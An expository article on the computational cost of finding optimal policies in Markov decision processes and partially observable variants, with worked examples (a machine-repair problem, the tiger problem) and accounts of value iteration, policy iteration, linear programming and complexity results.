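# The cost of computing optimal policies, and how agents with limited computation decide

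## Decision problems, policies and what counts as a query

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects both its immediate reward and the situation it faces next. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Restocking a shop, treating a chronic illness and playing chess are all examples. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation that could arise, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy outperforms. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study how to run things efficiently, worked out the basic theory in the 1950s, and economists, computer scientists and psychologists now use it too.

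Computing an optimal policy takes time, memory and energy. Some problems need very little of these, while others need more than any computer could supply. An agent with limited computing power therefore often has to act on a suboptimal policy, and has to judge how much more computation an improvement is worth.

### States, rewards and value

A state describes everything about the agent's situation that matters for what happens next and later. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward (a number, negative if it is a penalty) and moves to a next state, which may be random. The horizon is the number of steps for which the agent makes decisions. It can be infinite, which is the natural choice when nobody knows when the process will end.

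Over an infinite horizon, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 100 at every step have the same infinite total, as the textbook section *Decision Processes* points out, so the total cannot be used to rank them. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), a discount factor of 0.9 limits the total to at most ten times the largest single reward. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) also interpret the discounted sum as the total reward the agent would expect if the process stopped with probability 1 − γ after every step. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, with later rewards discounted if the problem specifies a discount factor. This value depends on the agent's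 starting state.

If the agent always sees the state, and the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Decision Processes* gives the example of Sam, who is either healthy or sick and chooses each weekend whether to party or relax. When Sam is healthy, partying gives a reward of 10 and relaxing gives 7; when Sam is sick, the rewards are 2 and 0. But partying also makes Sam more likely to be sick the next weekend. A healthy Sam has a 30 percent chance of becoming sick after partying and a 5 percent chance after relaxing, while a sick Sam has a 10 percent chance of recovering after partying and a 50 percent chance after relaxing. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. By relaxing when sick, Sam gives up a reward of 2 now for a better chance of reaching the healthy state, which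 has a value of 35.71, compared with 23.81 for the sick state.

Often the agent cannot see the state and receives only observations that give partial information about it. Such a problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. In the textbook problem *Crying Baby*, the agent is a caregiver who can feed the baby, sing to it or ignore it. The hidden state is whether the baby is hungry, and the observation is whether it cries. Suppose the caregiver knows that the baby is sated, ignores it for one step and then hears crying. A sated baby becomes hungry with probability 0.1; a hungry baby cries with probability 0.8 and a sated one with probability 0.1. The probability that this baby is hungry is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47 percent. If the caregiver had sung instead, crying would have shown that the baby was hungry, because in this model a sated baby never cries during a song. Singing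 reduces the reward by 0.5 and does not feed the baby, so its only use is to provide information. The best infinite-horizon policy, with discount factor 0.9, never includes singing, but the best policy for some finite horizons does.

A policy must supply an action at every decision point. In an infinite-horizon MDP the decision points are the states, but in a POMDP, where the agent observes the state only partially, they are histories. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define a policy as a mapping from sequences of observations to actions. (An MDP is the special case in which each observation reveals the state.) With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 histories of length ten. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how an agent can condense its history into a belief state, which gives a probability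 for each possible state. The agent updates it after every observation, as the caregiver did above. The belief state retains everything in the history that bears on the future, but beliefs vary continuously, so even a problem with two hidden states has infinitely many of them.

### A machine with eight policies

A small MDP illustrates all of this with numbers. A machine is good, worn or broken, and in each period its owner either runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it worn, while repairing it earns 0 and leaves it good. Running a worn machine earns 6 and breaks it, while repairing it costs 4 and makes it good. Trying to run a broken machine earns 0 and leaves it broken, while repairing it costs 8 and makes it good. Nothing is random, the horizon is infinite and the discount factor is 0.9. Machine replacement is a standard exercise, and a textbook appendix, *Problems*,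 lists a harder, partially observed version, also with three states.

Two actions in each of three states make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies.

| When good | When worn | When broken | Value from good | Value from worn | Value from broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | repair | repair | 33.68 | 26.32 | 22.32 |
| run | repair | run | 33.68 | 26.32 | 0 |
| run | run | repair | 32.92 | 25.46 | 21.62 |
| run | run | run | 15.40 | 6.00 | 0 |
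| repair | run | run | 0 | 6.00 | 0 |
| repair | run | repair | 0 | −1.20 | −8.00 |
| repair | repair | run | 0 | −4.00 | 0 |
| repair | repair | repair | 0 | −4.00 | −8.00 |

The best policy, shown in the first row, is to run the machine when it is good and repair it otherwise. A good machine then earns 10, costs 4 in the next period, and is good again in the one after. Its value V satisfies V = 10 − 0.9 × 4 + 0.81V, so V = 6.4/0.19 = 33.68. If the owner repairs the machine only when it is broken, the rewards repeat every three periods as 10, 6 and −8, so V = 10 + 5.4 − 6.48 + 0.729V and V = 32.92.

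The second row ties with the first from the good and worn states, because an owner who repairs a worn machine never ends up with a broken one. The rows differ only when the owner starts with a broken machine, but then the difference is large. An optimal policy has to be best from every state, so only the first row qualifies. In an infinite-horizon discounted MDP, some policy that depends on the state alone is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Without this guarantee, one policy might be best from one state and a different policy from another. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) cite the theorem in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, and it goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957.

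Bellman also supplied the equation that such a policy must satisfy. Write R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ comes next. The optimal value V* of each state is then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

In words, the best achievable value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state. The equation has exactly one solution, so a policy whose values satisfy it in every state is optimal, and this can be checked without comparing the policy with others. For the best policy, the check takes six calculations. In the good state, running gives 10 + 0.9 × 26.32 = 33.68 and repairing gives 0.9 × 33.68 = 30.32. In the worn state, repairing gives −4 + 0.9 × 33.68 = 26.32 and running gives 6 + 0.9 × 22.32 = 26.08. In the broken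 state, repairing gives 22.32 and running gives 20.08. The policy chooses the action with the larger value in every state. The second-best policy fails the check because it runs in the worn state, for a value of 25.46, when repairing once and then following the policy would give 25.62. Dynamic programming methods use this equation to find an optimal policy without listing every policy.

The margin in the worn state is thin and depends on the assumptions. With a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, repairing only when the machine is broken becomes the best policy, at 19.84 against 18.89 for the earlier repair, because the future cost of fixing a broken machine counts for less. With a finite horizon, the owner of a worn machine should run it when one or two periods are left, since there is no time to earn back the repair, but should repair it when three are left and run it when four are left.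 An optimal policy for a finite horizon must therefore account for the time remaining as well as the state, which multiplies the decision points.

### Three things that go by the name of query

Results about the computation needed for planning often state how many queries are enough, or how many any method must make. "Query" can mean at least three different kinds of request, and a bound on one kind can mislead if it is read as a bound on another.

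A policy evaluation is the computation of the value of one complete policy. Because a fixed policy leaves nothing to maximise, Bellman's equation loses its max and becomes an ordinary linear equation for each state:

$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V_\pi(s'),$$

where π(s) is the action that policy π assigns to state s. The machine has three such equations per policy, and filling in the table above took eight evaluations. For N states, Littman and colleagues put the work of solving the equations at about N³ arithmetic steps, so a thousand states mean something like a billion steps for a single policy. Anyone who searches by exhaustive enumeration pays that once for every policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

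A decision-point query is a request for the best action at one decision point. A complete policy for the machine consists of three answers, one for each state. For a problem with very many states, even writing the answers down is infeasible, which *Online Planning in MDPs* (Silver, 2025), a set of lecture slides on robot planning, calls the "dealbreaker". But an agent in the middle of a task rarely needs all the answers, because it is in one state and needs one action. An owner who starts with a good machine and follows the best answers will only ever ask about two of the three states. The lecture notes *Local Planning* use this observation to define a local planner, which takes a single state and returns a single action. The agent calls it again at each step.

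The third kind of request goes to a simulator, which is a model of the world. The planner submits a state and an action, and the simulator returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, place this kind of access between a full table of probabilities and direct experience. It gives less information than the table because each reply is only a sample. It gives more than experience because the planner can ask about any state at any time, whereas an owner who learns by doing must break a machine to find out what happens to a broken one. Six simulator queries are enough to learn the full model of the deterministic machine. Sam's outcomes are random, so even after a hundred queries about partying while healthy, an estimate of the 70 percent chance of staying healthy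 would typically be off by four or five percentage points.

A planner may make thousands of simulator queries to answer one decision-point query. *Local Planning* measures a planner by the largest number of simulator queries it makes for one state, over all MDPs and all starting states. An agent that makes "one query per step" may therefore need little computation or an impractical amount, depending on what answers the query and how.

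### Growth and the complexity classes

A problem is called easy or hard according to how the work of solving it grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, up to a constant factor. It takes exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. At a billion steps per second and n = 60, n³ steps take about a fifth of a millisecond, while 2ⁿ steps take about 37 years. At n = 100, n³ steps take one millisecond and 2ⁿ steps take about 40 trillion years. Doubling the computer's speed increases the n that the exponential algorithm can handle in the same time by only one.

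An algorithm's complexity depends on how its input is written, because running time is measured against the input's length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of factoring a number x by trying every smaller divisor. This takes about x steps, which is exponential in the number of digits needed to write x. Sixty binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. The same issue arises in decision problems. A table needs an entry for every state and action, but a succinct description, which specifies the state through its variables, can be far shorter. Sixty yes-or-no variables define 2⁶⁰ states, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states may be exponential in the length of the description.

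Complexity theorists classify problems with yes-or-no answers, so they turn optimisation into the question of whether some policy achieves a value of at least K. For the good machine, the answer is yes at K = 33 and no at K = 34. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. EXPTIME (often written EXP) allows time up to 2 raised to a polynomial in n. NEXP contains the problems for which every yes answer has evidence, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

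Each class contains the ones before it. Bernstein and colleagues note that P and EXPTIME are provably different, and that most theorists strongly believe P and NP differ. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into it, so it is as hard as any problem in the class.

Decision problems about optimal policies range in complexity from P to NEXP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that MDPs are complete for P. The problem is complete for NP with no observations and for PSPACE with partial observations. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, report that MDPs with succinct descriptions are complete for EXPTIME. Bernstein and colleagues proved the problem complete for NEXP when two or more agents must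 cooperate, each agent sees only its own observations, and the horizon is shorter than the number of states. The evidence to check is then a policy for every agent, with an action for each history the agent might observe, and the number of histories is exponential in the horizon.

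## How many policies there are

The most direct way to find an optimal policy is to evaluate every policy and keep the best. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that starts with any policy, evaluates the others one at a time, and switches whenever one does at least as well as the current choice. Running the evaluations in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce how many are needed.

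The list can leave out the infinitely many policies that choose actions at random, because an agent never needs one to get the highest expected reward. *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (2022) notes that an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal deterministic policy. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove the same for teams of cooperating agents with a finite horizon. The counts below therefore include only deterministic policies.

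### When the agent sees the state

Suppose an MDP has n states and m actions. A policy picks one of the m actions for each state. Any choice in one state can go with any choice in another, so the number of policies is m × m × … × m, or mⁿ. The machine has three states and two actions, which gives the 2³ = 8 policies in the table above.

A problem with four actions and 20 states has about 1.1 × 10¹² policies, and a computer that evaluates a billion policies a second can evaluate them all in 18 minutes. With 30 states, this would take about 36 years. A robot that can move up, down, left or right on a 10 by 10 grid has 100 states and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ policies. Evaluating them all would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years, whereas the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

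A billion evaluations a second is a generous assumption. Evaluating one policy takes roughly N³ arithmetic steps, or a million for the grid, so the computer would have to perform 10¹⁵ steps a second. A computer a billion times faster could handle only 15 more states in the same time, because 4¹⁵ is about a billion.

With a finite horizon there are more policies, because the best action can depend on how much time is left. Over four periods, the machine's owner needs an action for each of three states in each period, which makes 12 decisions and 2¹² = 4,096 policies instead of eight. In general there are m to the power nT policies, where T is the horizon.

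### The tiger problem

If the agent cannot see the state, its decision points are histories, and the number of policies grows much faster. The standard small example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, with equal probability. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the door with the reward yields 10, opening the door with the tiger yields −100, and listening yields −1. The two possible observations are hearing the tiger on the left and hearing it on the right. Listening gives the correct side 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the problem starts again. The sound that follows an opening carries no information.

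A policy for this problem is a tree. The agent takes its first action before it has observed anything, which is one decision point. Its second action can depend on one observation, which gives two decision points, and its third on two observations, which gives four. With k possible observations and a horizon of T, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{T-1} = \frac{k^T - 1}{k - 1}.$$

Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, derive the number of policies from this. Each decision point can take any of the m actions, so there are

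$$m^{(k^T-1)/(k-1)}$$

policies. At horizon 3 the tiger problem has seven decision points and 3⁷ = 2,187 policies.

The histories don't have to include the agent's own past actions because, as Oliehoek and colleagues explain, an agent with a deterministic policy can work out what it did from what it observed. Including the actions would give 43 histories at horizon 3, and 3⁴³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁰, policies. Most of the extra policies differ only in what they prescribe after actions that the agent would never have taken, so they produce identical behaviour.

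Under the best of the 2,187 policies for an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is, the agent listens twice, whatever it hears first. If both sounds come from the same side, it opens the door on the other side. If they disagree, it listens once more. Opening a door is better than listening only when the agent is more than 90 percent sure where the tiger is. One sound makes it 85 percent sure, and two matching sounds make it 97 percent sure. The policy's expected total reward is 2.72, compared with −3 for listening three times.

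At horizon 4 there are 14,348,907 policies, which a computer that evaluates a billion policies per second can get through in about 14 milliseconds. At horizon 5 there are about 6.2 × 10¹⁴, and evaluating them takes the same computer a week. At horizon 6 it would take 36 trillion years, and even a computer a billion times faster would need about 36,000 years.

### Two agents who cannot talk

In a version for two agents, both stand in front of the doors and have the same three actions. Each hears the tiger independently, with the same 85 percent accuracy, and neither can observe what the other hears or does. They share the rewards. Opening the correct door together brings a larger reward than opening it alone, and opening the wrong one together brings a smaller penalty, so the agents do better when they act together.

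A solution is now a joint policy, with one tree for each agent. Any two trees can be paired, so the number of joint policies is the square of the number for a single agent. That gives 4,782,969 joint policies at horizon 3 and about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ at horizon 4. The agents cannot shorten the search by choosing their trees separately, because the value of opening a door at a given step depends on how likely the partner is to open it too.

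Each evaluation also takes more computation. According to Oliehoek and colleagues, the amount is proportional to the number of states times the number of joint observation histories. For two agents at horizon 5, this product is 2 × 4⁵, or 2,048.

The number of joint policies for N agents is the single-agent count raised to the power N, though not all of them need to be evaluated separately. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, consider 12 interchangeable agents with two actions and two observations. Over two steps each agent has eight policies, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint policies. But if it matters only how many agents follow each policy, not which ones, there are 50,388 cases to distinguish.

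### Policies and decision points

Writing down one complete policy takes one decision-point query for each node of the tree, which is far fewer steps than going through every policy. The table gives both counts for the tiger problem.

| Horizon | Decision points, one agent | Policies, one agent | Joint policies, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
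| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 6 | 63 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁸⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁹⁷⁶ |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | a number with 500,298 digits | a number with 1,000,595 digits |

Each extra step roughly doubles the number of decision points, so that number grows exponentially with the horizon. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. A tree for one more step consists of one of three first actions and a separate shorter tree to follow after each of the two observations. If there are P policies at one horizon, there are therefore 3 × P × P at the next. For example, 2,187 policies at one horizon become 3 × 2,187² = 14,348,907 at the next.

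A computer can easily store a table of a million decision points. Filling it in is harder, because the best action at one point depends on what the agent will do later. One way is to search through every possible sequence of actions and observations. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, give the amount of computation this takes as the number of actions times the number of observations, raised to the power of the horizon. For the tiger problem, that is 6⁵ = 7,776 at horizon 5, about 60 million at horizon 10, and 3.7 × 10¹⁵ at horizon 20. The last figure is a lot of computation, but it is far smaller than the number of policies at that horizon, which has half a million digits.

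Decision points can often be merged. An agent that has listened 19 times in a row could have heard any of 524,288 sequences, but its belief about the tiger depends only on how many of the sounds came from the left, so it can have just 20 different beliefs. Boutilier and Poole note in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* that belief states sometimes avoid the exponential growth of history-based policies in this way.

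Another option is to have each agent forget all but its most recent observations, as Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) do in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**. This reduces the number of policies but may rule out the optimal one. If a single agent in the tiger problem remembers only its last two observations, a 20-step policy has 75 decision points instead of 1,048,575. That still allows about 6 × 10³⁵ policies, far too many to enumerate.

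### Why a long list need not mean a hard problem

With this many policies, finding an optimal one would be infeasible if the only way to learn anything about a policy were to evaluate it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this situation with the task of finding the longest straw in a large, disordered heap. Any unmeasured straw could be the longest, so certainty requires measuring them all.

Policies share parts, so a fact about one part applies to every policy that contains it. In the tiger problem at horizon 3, two-thirds of the policies (1,458) begin by opening a door. An agent that has no information about where the tiger is loses 45 on average by doing this. It then knows just as little with two steps left, and the best it can do is lose another 2. All 1,458 policies are therefore worth −47 or less, which is worse than listening three times, so an agent can rule them out without evaluating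 any of them.

Shortest-path problems can be solved without evaluating every policy. Suppose the robot on the 10 by 10 grid has to reach an exit in as few moves as possible, and its moves always succeed. Breadth-first search starts at the exit and marks the neighbouring cells as one move away. It then marks their unmarked neighbours as two moves away, and continues until it has marked every cell from which the exit is reachable. The optimal policy is to move to any neighbour with a lower number. The search checks four moves for each of 100 cells, or about 400 moves in all, instead of evaluating 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ policies. A random guess would almost certainly fail, since on an empty grid with the exit in a corner, only about one policy in 1.7 × 10³⁵ is optimal. *Lever* (2026) uses breadth-first search to check that randomly generated grids contain a safe path, on grids of up to 16 by 16 cells, which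 have about 10¹⁵⁴ policies at the largest size.

Better methods also work on the tiger problem. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the 27 two-step policies are ever the best choice, whatever the agent believes at the start. By discarding useless policies at each step, they solved a discounted version out to 105 steps, where a full tree would have about 4 × 10³¹ decision points. Under the long-run policy they found, an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is keeps listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then opens the door on the side where it heard the tiger less often.

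In the two-agent tiger problem at horizon 4, each agent has more than 14 million policies but only 777 possible sequences of actions and observations. Aras and colleagues represented a policy as a selection from these sequences and solved the problem in 72 seconds. The only earlier method that could solve it took hours.

A larger count does not always mean a harder problem. A robot that sees its position among 100 cells has 4¹⁰⁰ policies. So does a robot that sees nothing and must fix 100 moves in advance, since it has only one possible history at each step. Yet planning is P-complete for the first robot and NP-complete for the second. If the two agents facing the tiger could freely share everything they heard, they could act as a single agent with nine joint actions and four joint observations. At horizon 3 they would have about 10²⁰ policies instead of 4.8 million, even though their planning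 problem would belong to a lower complexity class, PSPACE instead of NEXP.

There are therefore too many policies to enumerate in all but tiny problems, but their number doesn't determine how well other methods will do, so that has to be proved for each method separately. Policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a single policy, found the optimum of a grid world in eight or nine rounds in the experiments of *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024). However, *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the standard version of policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds even when nothing is random.

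## Exact algorithms when every state can be listed

When a table can hold every state and action of an MDP, several methods can find an optimal policy without listing every policy. Value iteration repeatedly corrects an estimate of the optimal values. Howard's policy iteration and Dantzig's rule repeatedly improve a policy. A fourth method turns the problem into a linear program. All four use Bellman's equation, but their worst-case running times differ enormously.

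### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every state, usually zero. In each sweep it puts the current guesses into the right-hand side of Bellman's equation and takes the results as the new guesses:

$$V_{t+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_t(s') \Big].$$

For the machine, with a discount factor of 0.9, the sweeps go as follows.

| Sweep | Good | Worn | Broken | Best action when good, worn, broken |
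|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 0 | run, run, run |
| 2 | 15.40 | 6.00 | 1.00 | run, run, repair |
| 3 | 15.40 | 9.86 | 5.86 | run, repair, repair |
| 4 | 18.87 | 11.27 | 5.86 | run, run, repair |
| 5 | 20.15 | 12.99 | 8.99 | run, repair, repair |
| 10 | 25.81 | 18.32 | 14.32 | run, repair, repair |
| 74 | 33.67 | 26.31 | 22.31 | run, repair, repair |

If the guesses start at zero, the numbers after sweep t are the exact optimal values for an owner with t periods left. A problem with a finite horizon of T steps therefore takes exactly T sweeps. The best action for a worn machine switches back and forth in the early rows because it depends on how many periods are left. With an infinite horizon, the guesses only approach the optimal values. For the machine, the actions are optimal from the fifth sweep onward, but all three values take 74 sweeps to come within 0.01 of optimal.

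With n states and m actions per state, one sweep takes about n²m arithmetic steps, because each of the nm pairs of state and action needs an average over up to n next states. The number of sweeps depends mainly on the discount factor. Each sweep multiplies the old guesses by γ before using them, so the largest error shrinks by at least that factor. If no reward is larger than R in size, the error starts at no more than R/(1 − γ), and it is below ε after

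$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{R}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

sweeps. For the machine this formula guarantees an error below 0.01 after 93 sweeps, slightly more than the 74 it really takes. With a discount factor of 0.99 the guarantee rises to about 1,150 sweeps, and with 0.999 to about 13,800. The reason is that a sweep looks only one step further ahead. When rewards a thousand steps away still matter, it takes thousands of sweeps to count them.

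Value iteration can be slow even on a tiny problem. Suppose an agent can take 98 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.99, the stream is worth 99, so waiting is better. But value iteration ranks the 98 higher for its first 458 sweeps, because it has not yet added up enough of the stream. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a choice between 998 now and a stream worth 999, it ranks the wrong action higher for 6,904 sweeps.

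A planner can bound its error without knowing the optimal values. If the discount factor is γ and no guess changed by more than δ in the last sweep, every guess is within γδ/(1 − γ) of its optimal value. This bound is 9δ when γ is 0.9 and 999δ when γ is 0.999, so a small change is weak evidence of a good answer when γ is near 1.

### Improving a policy instead

Ronald Howard published policy iteration in 1960. It starts with any policy and repeats two steps. First it evaluates the policy exactly by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Then it finds, for each state, the action that would be best if the agent took it once and followed the current policy from then on. It switches to that action simultaneously in every state where doing so is strictly better. When no switch would improve the policy, the policy satisfies Bellman's equation and is therefore optimal.

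Suppose the machine's owner starts with the policy of always running it.

| State | Value under "always run" | Run once, then follow the policy | Repair once, then follow the policy | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 15.40 | 15.40 | 13.86 | run |
| Worn | 6.00 | 6.00 | 9.86 | repair |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 5.86 | repair |

After a single improvement, the new policy is optimal. A second evaluation confirms that no further improvement is possible, so policy iteration needs two evaluations, while enumeration needs eight. The starting policy makes little difference here, since none of the eight possible starts needs more than three evaluations. For example, starting from "always repair", the first improvement gives "always run" and the second gives the optimal policy.

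Policy iteration never makes a policy worse. If deviating once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy from every state, then deviating at every visit is too, because the same argument applies at each later visit. Each round therefore produces a strictly better policy or stops, so policy iteration never evaluates the same policy twice and needs at most as many rounds as there are policies.

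Policy iteration also picks the stream over the 98 at its first improvement. Its evaluation step solves V = 1 + 0.99V for the stream, which gives V = 100 without adding up the payments one by one. However, each round takes about n³ + n²m operations, compared with n²m for a sweep of value iteration.

Dantzig's rule performs the same evaluation, but then changes the action only in the state with the largest improvement and evaluates again. Under "always run", repairing a broken machine gains 5.86 and repairing a worn one gains 3.86, so the rule changes only the action for the broken machine. The only remaining improvement is then to repair a worn machine as well, which gains 0.16. With that change, the rule reaches the optimum after two changes and three evaluations. It is slower on this example than Howard's method, which made both changes together.

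### The linear program

A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest or largest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), George Dantzig invented the simplex method to solve such problems when the US Air Force wanted better ways to allocate limited resources. His rule for choosing the next improvement comes from that method.

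Bellman's equation contains a maximum, so it isn't linear. But a number is at least as large as the maximum of several others exactly when it is at least as large as each of them. This gives one linear inequality for each pair of state and action:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \ \text{ for all } s, a.$$

The linear program for the machine has three unknowns and six inequalities. For example, V(worn) must be at least 6 + 0.9 V(broken) and at least −4 + 0.9 V(good). The optimal values satisfy all six inequalities, and any other numbers that do are at least as large in every state, so minimizing the sum of the unknowns gives the optimal values. The minimum sum is 33.68 + 26.32 + 22.32 = 82.32. In each state, an action is optimal if its inequality holds with equality at these values. A problem the size of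 the robot's 10 by 10 grid needs only 100 unknowns and 400 inequalities.

Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. In the dual of this program, the unknowns are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The solutions that satisfy the dual's constraints form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond exactly to the deterministic policies. Two corners share an edge if their policies differ in only one state. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along these edges, so on an MDP it changes the policy's action in one state at a time. Dantzig's rule is one way to choose the next edge.

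General algorithms for linear programs can solve a discounted MDP in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and in the number of bits needed to write the rewards, probabilities and discount factor (Zhong and Ye, 2026, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*). This guarantee puts listed MDPs in the class P, but the running time still depends on the precision of the numbers. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes this dependence for the ellipsoid method, the first algorithm guaranteed to solve linear programs in polynomial time. When the numbers take more bits to write, each arithmetic operation takes longer and the number of operations also grows. Two MDPs with the same states and actions could therefore need very different numbers of operations only because one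 specifies its rewards to more decimal places.

The number of arithmetic operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, no matter how many digits the input numbers have.

### Bounds that depend on the discount factor

In 2005, Yinyu Ye gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for MDPs with a fixed discount factor. He adapted an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the feasible region rather than along its edges. In 2011, he proved that the two older methods, Dantzig's rule and Howard's policy iteration, are also strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed.

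The argument for the older methods shows that they gradually eliminate suboptimal actions. Each round of Howard's method reduces the error at least as much as a sweep of value iteration. After a block of rounds whose length depends only on the number of states and the discount factor, the current policy is so close to optimal that at least one suboptimal action from the start of the block is too poor ever to appear again. Since there are only nm state-action pairs, the method runs out of actions to eliminate after a polynomial number of blocks.

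If the discount factor γ is part of the input rather than fixed, Ye's bound can be exponential in the input's length, because the length of a block grows with 1/(1 − γ). This quantity is 10 when γ is 0.9, but about 10¹⁸ when γ is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰, which takes only about 60 binary digits to write.

John Fearnley (2010) constructed MDPs on which Howard's policy iteration needs exponentially many rounds to maximise the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. Romain Hollanders and colleagues (2012) extended the exponential bound to discounted rewards. Both constructions rely on random transitions, so they left open whether Howard's method is fast when every action has only one possible outcome. For that deterministic case, Ian Post and Ye (2015) proved that Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial for every discount factor.

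Evidence long suggested that Howard's method solves deterministic problems in a small number of rounds. Thomas Dueholm Hansen conjectured in 2012 that the number of rounds never exceeds the number of state-action pairs. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, 2025) presents examples that take more rounds, relative to the length of the input, than earlier examples did, but they are still consistent with the conjecture. One has 200 states and 15,050 state-action pairs, and Howard's method takes 5,347 rounds to solve it.

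Their examples contain a series of loops, each of which gives slightly more reward per step than the last, and a chain of states with high one-time rewards. Whenever the method finds a better loop, nearly all the other states switch to paths that lead straight to it. They then lengthen those paths by one link of the chain per round to collect the one-time rewards. The next loop becomes a state's best improvement only when the state has no more links to add. The states then switch to direct paths again, and the lengthening restarts. Finding the nth loop takes about n rounds after the previous one, so the total number of rounds grows with the square of the number of loops.

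### Policies that count in binary

Fifteen months later, *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (September 2026), by Han Zhong and Ye, settled the question by showing that the number of rounds Howard's method takes grows exponentially with the number of states on a family of deterministic, discounted MDPs with at most two actions per state. The machine is a small problem of the same basic form.

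In the constructed problem, successive policies represent consecutive binary numbers. The states form a ring of sections, and in each section the policy either goes straight on, which represents the digit 0, or takes a detour, which represents 1. The choices around the ring together form a binary number. With five sections, the policy for 01011 (eleven) is followed by the policy for 01100 (twelve). The construction also includes a second copy of the ring and a set of auxiliary states that carry information about the digits from one round to the next.

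The counter depends on two sets of rewards. One influences the comparisons in the auxiliary states so that a digit changes from 0 to 1 only when all the lower digits are already 1. The other makes a higher digit worth more than all the lower ones combined, so setting it to 1 increases the policy's value even though the lower digits return to 0. The policy therefore improves at every count, as policy iteration requires, but the method has to go through every number in turn.

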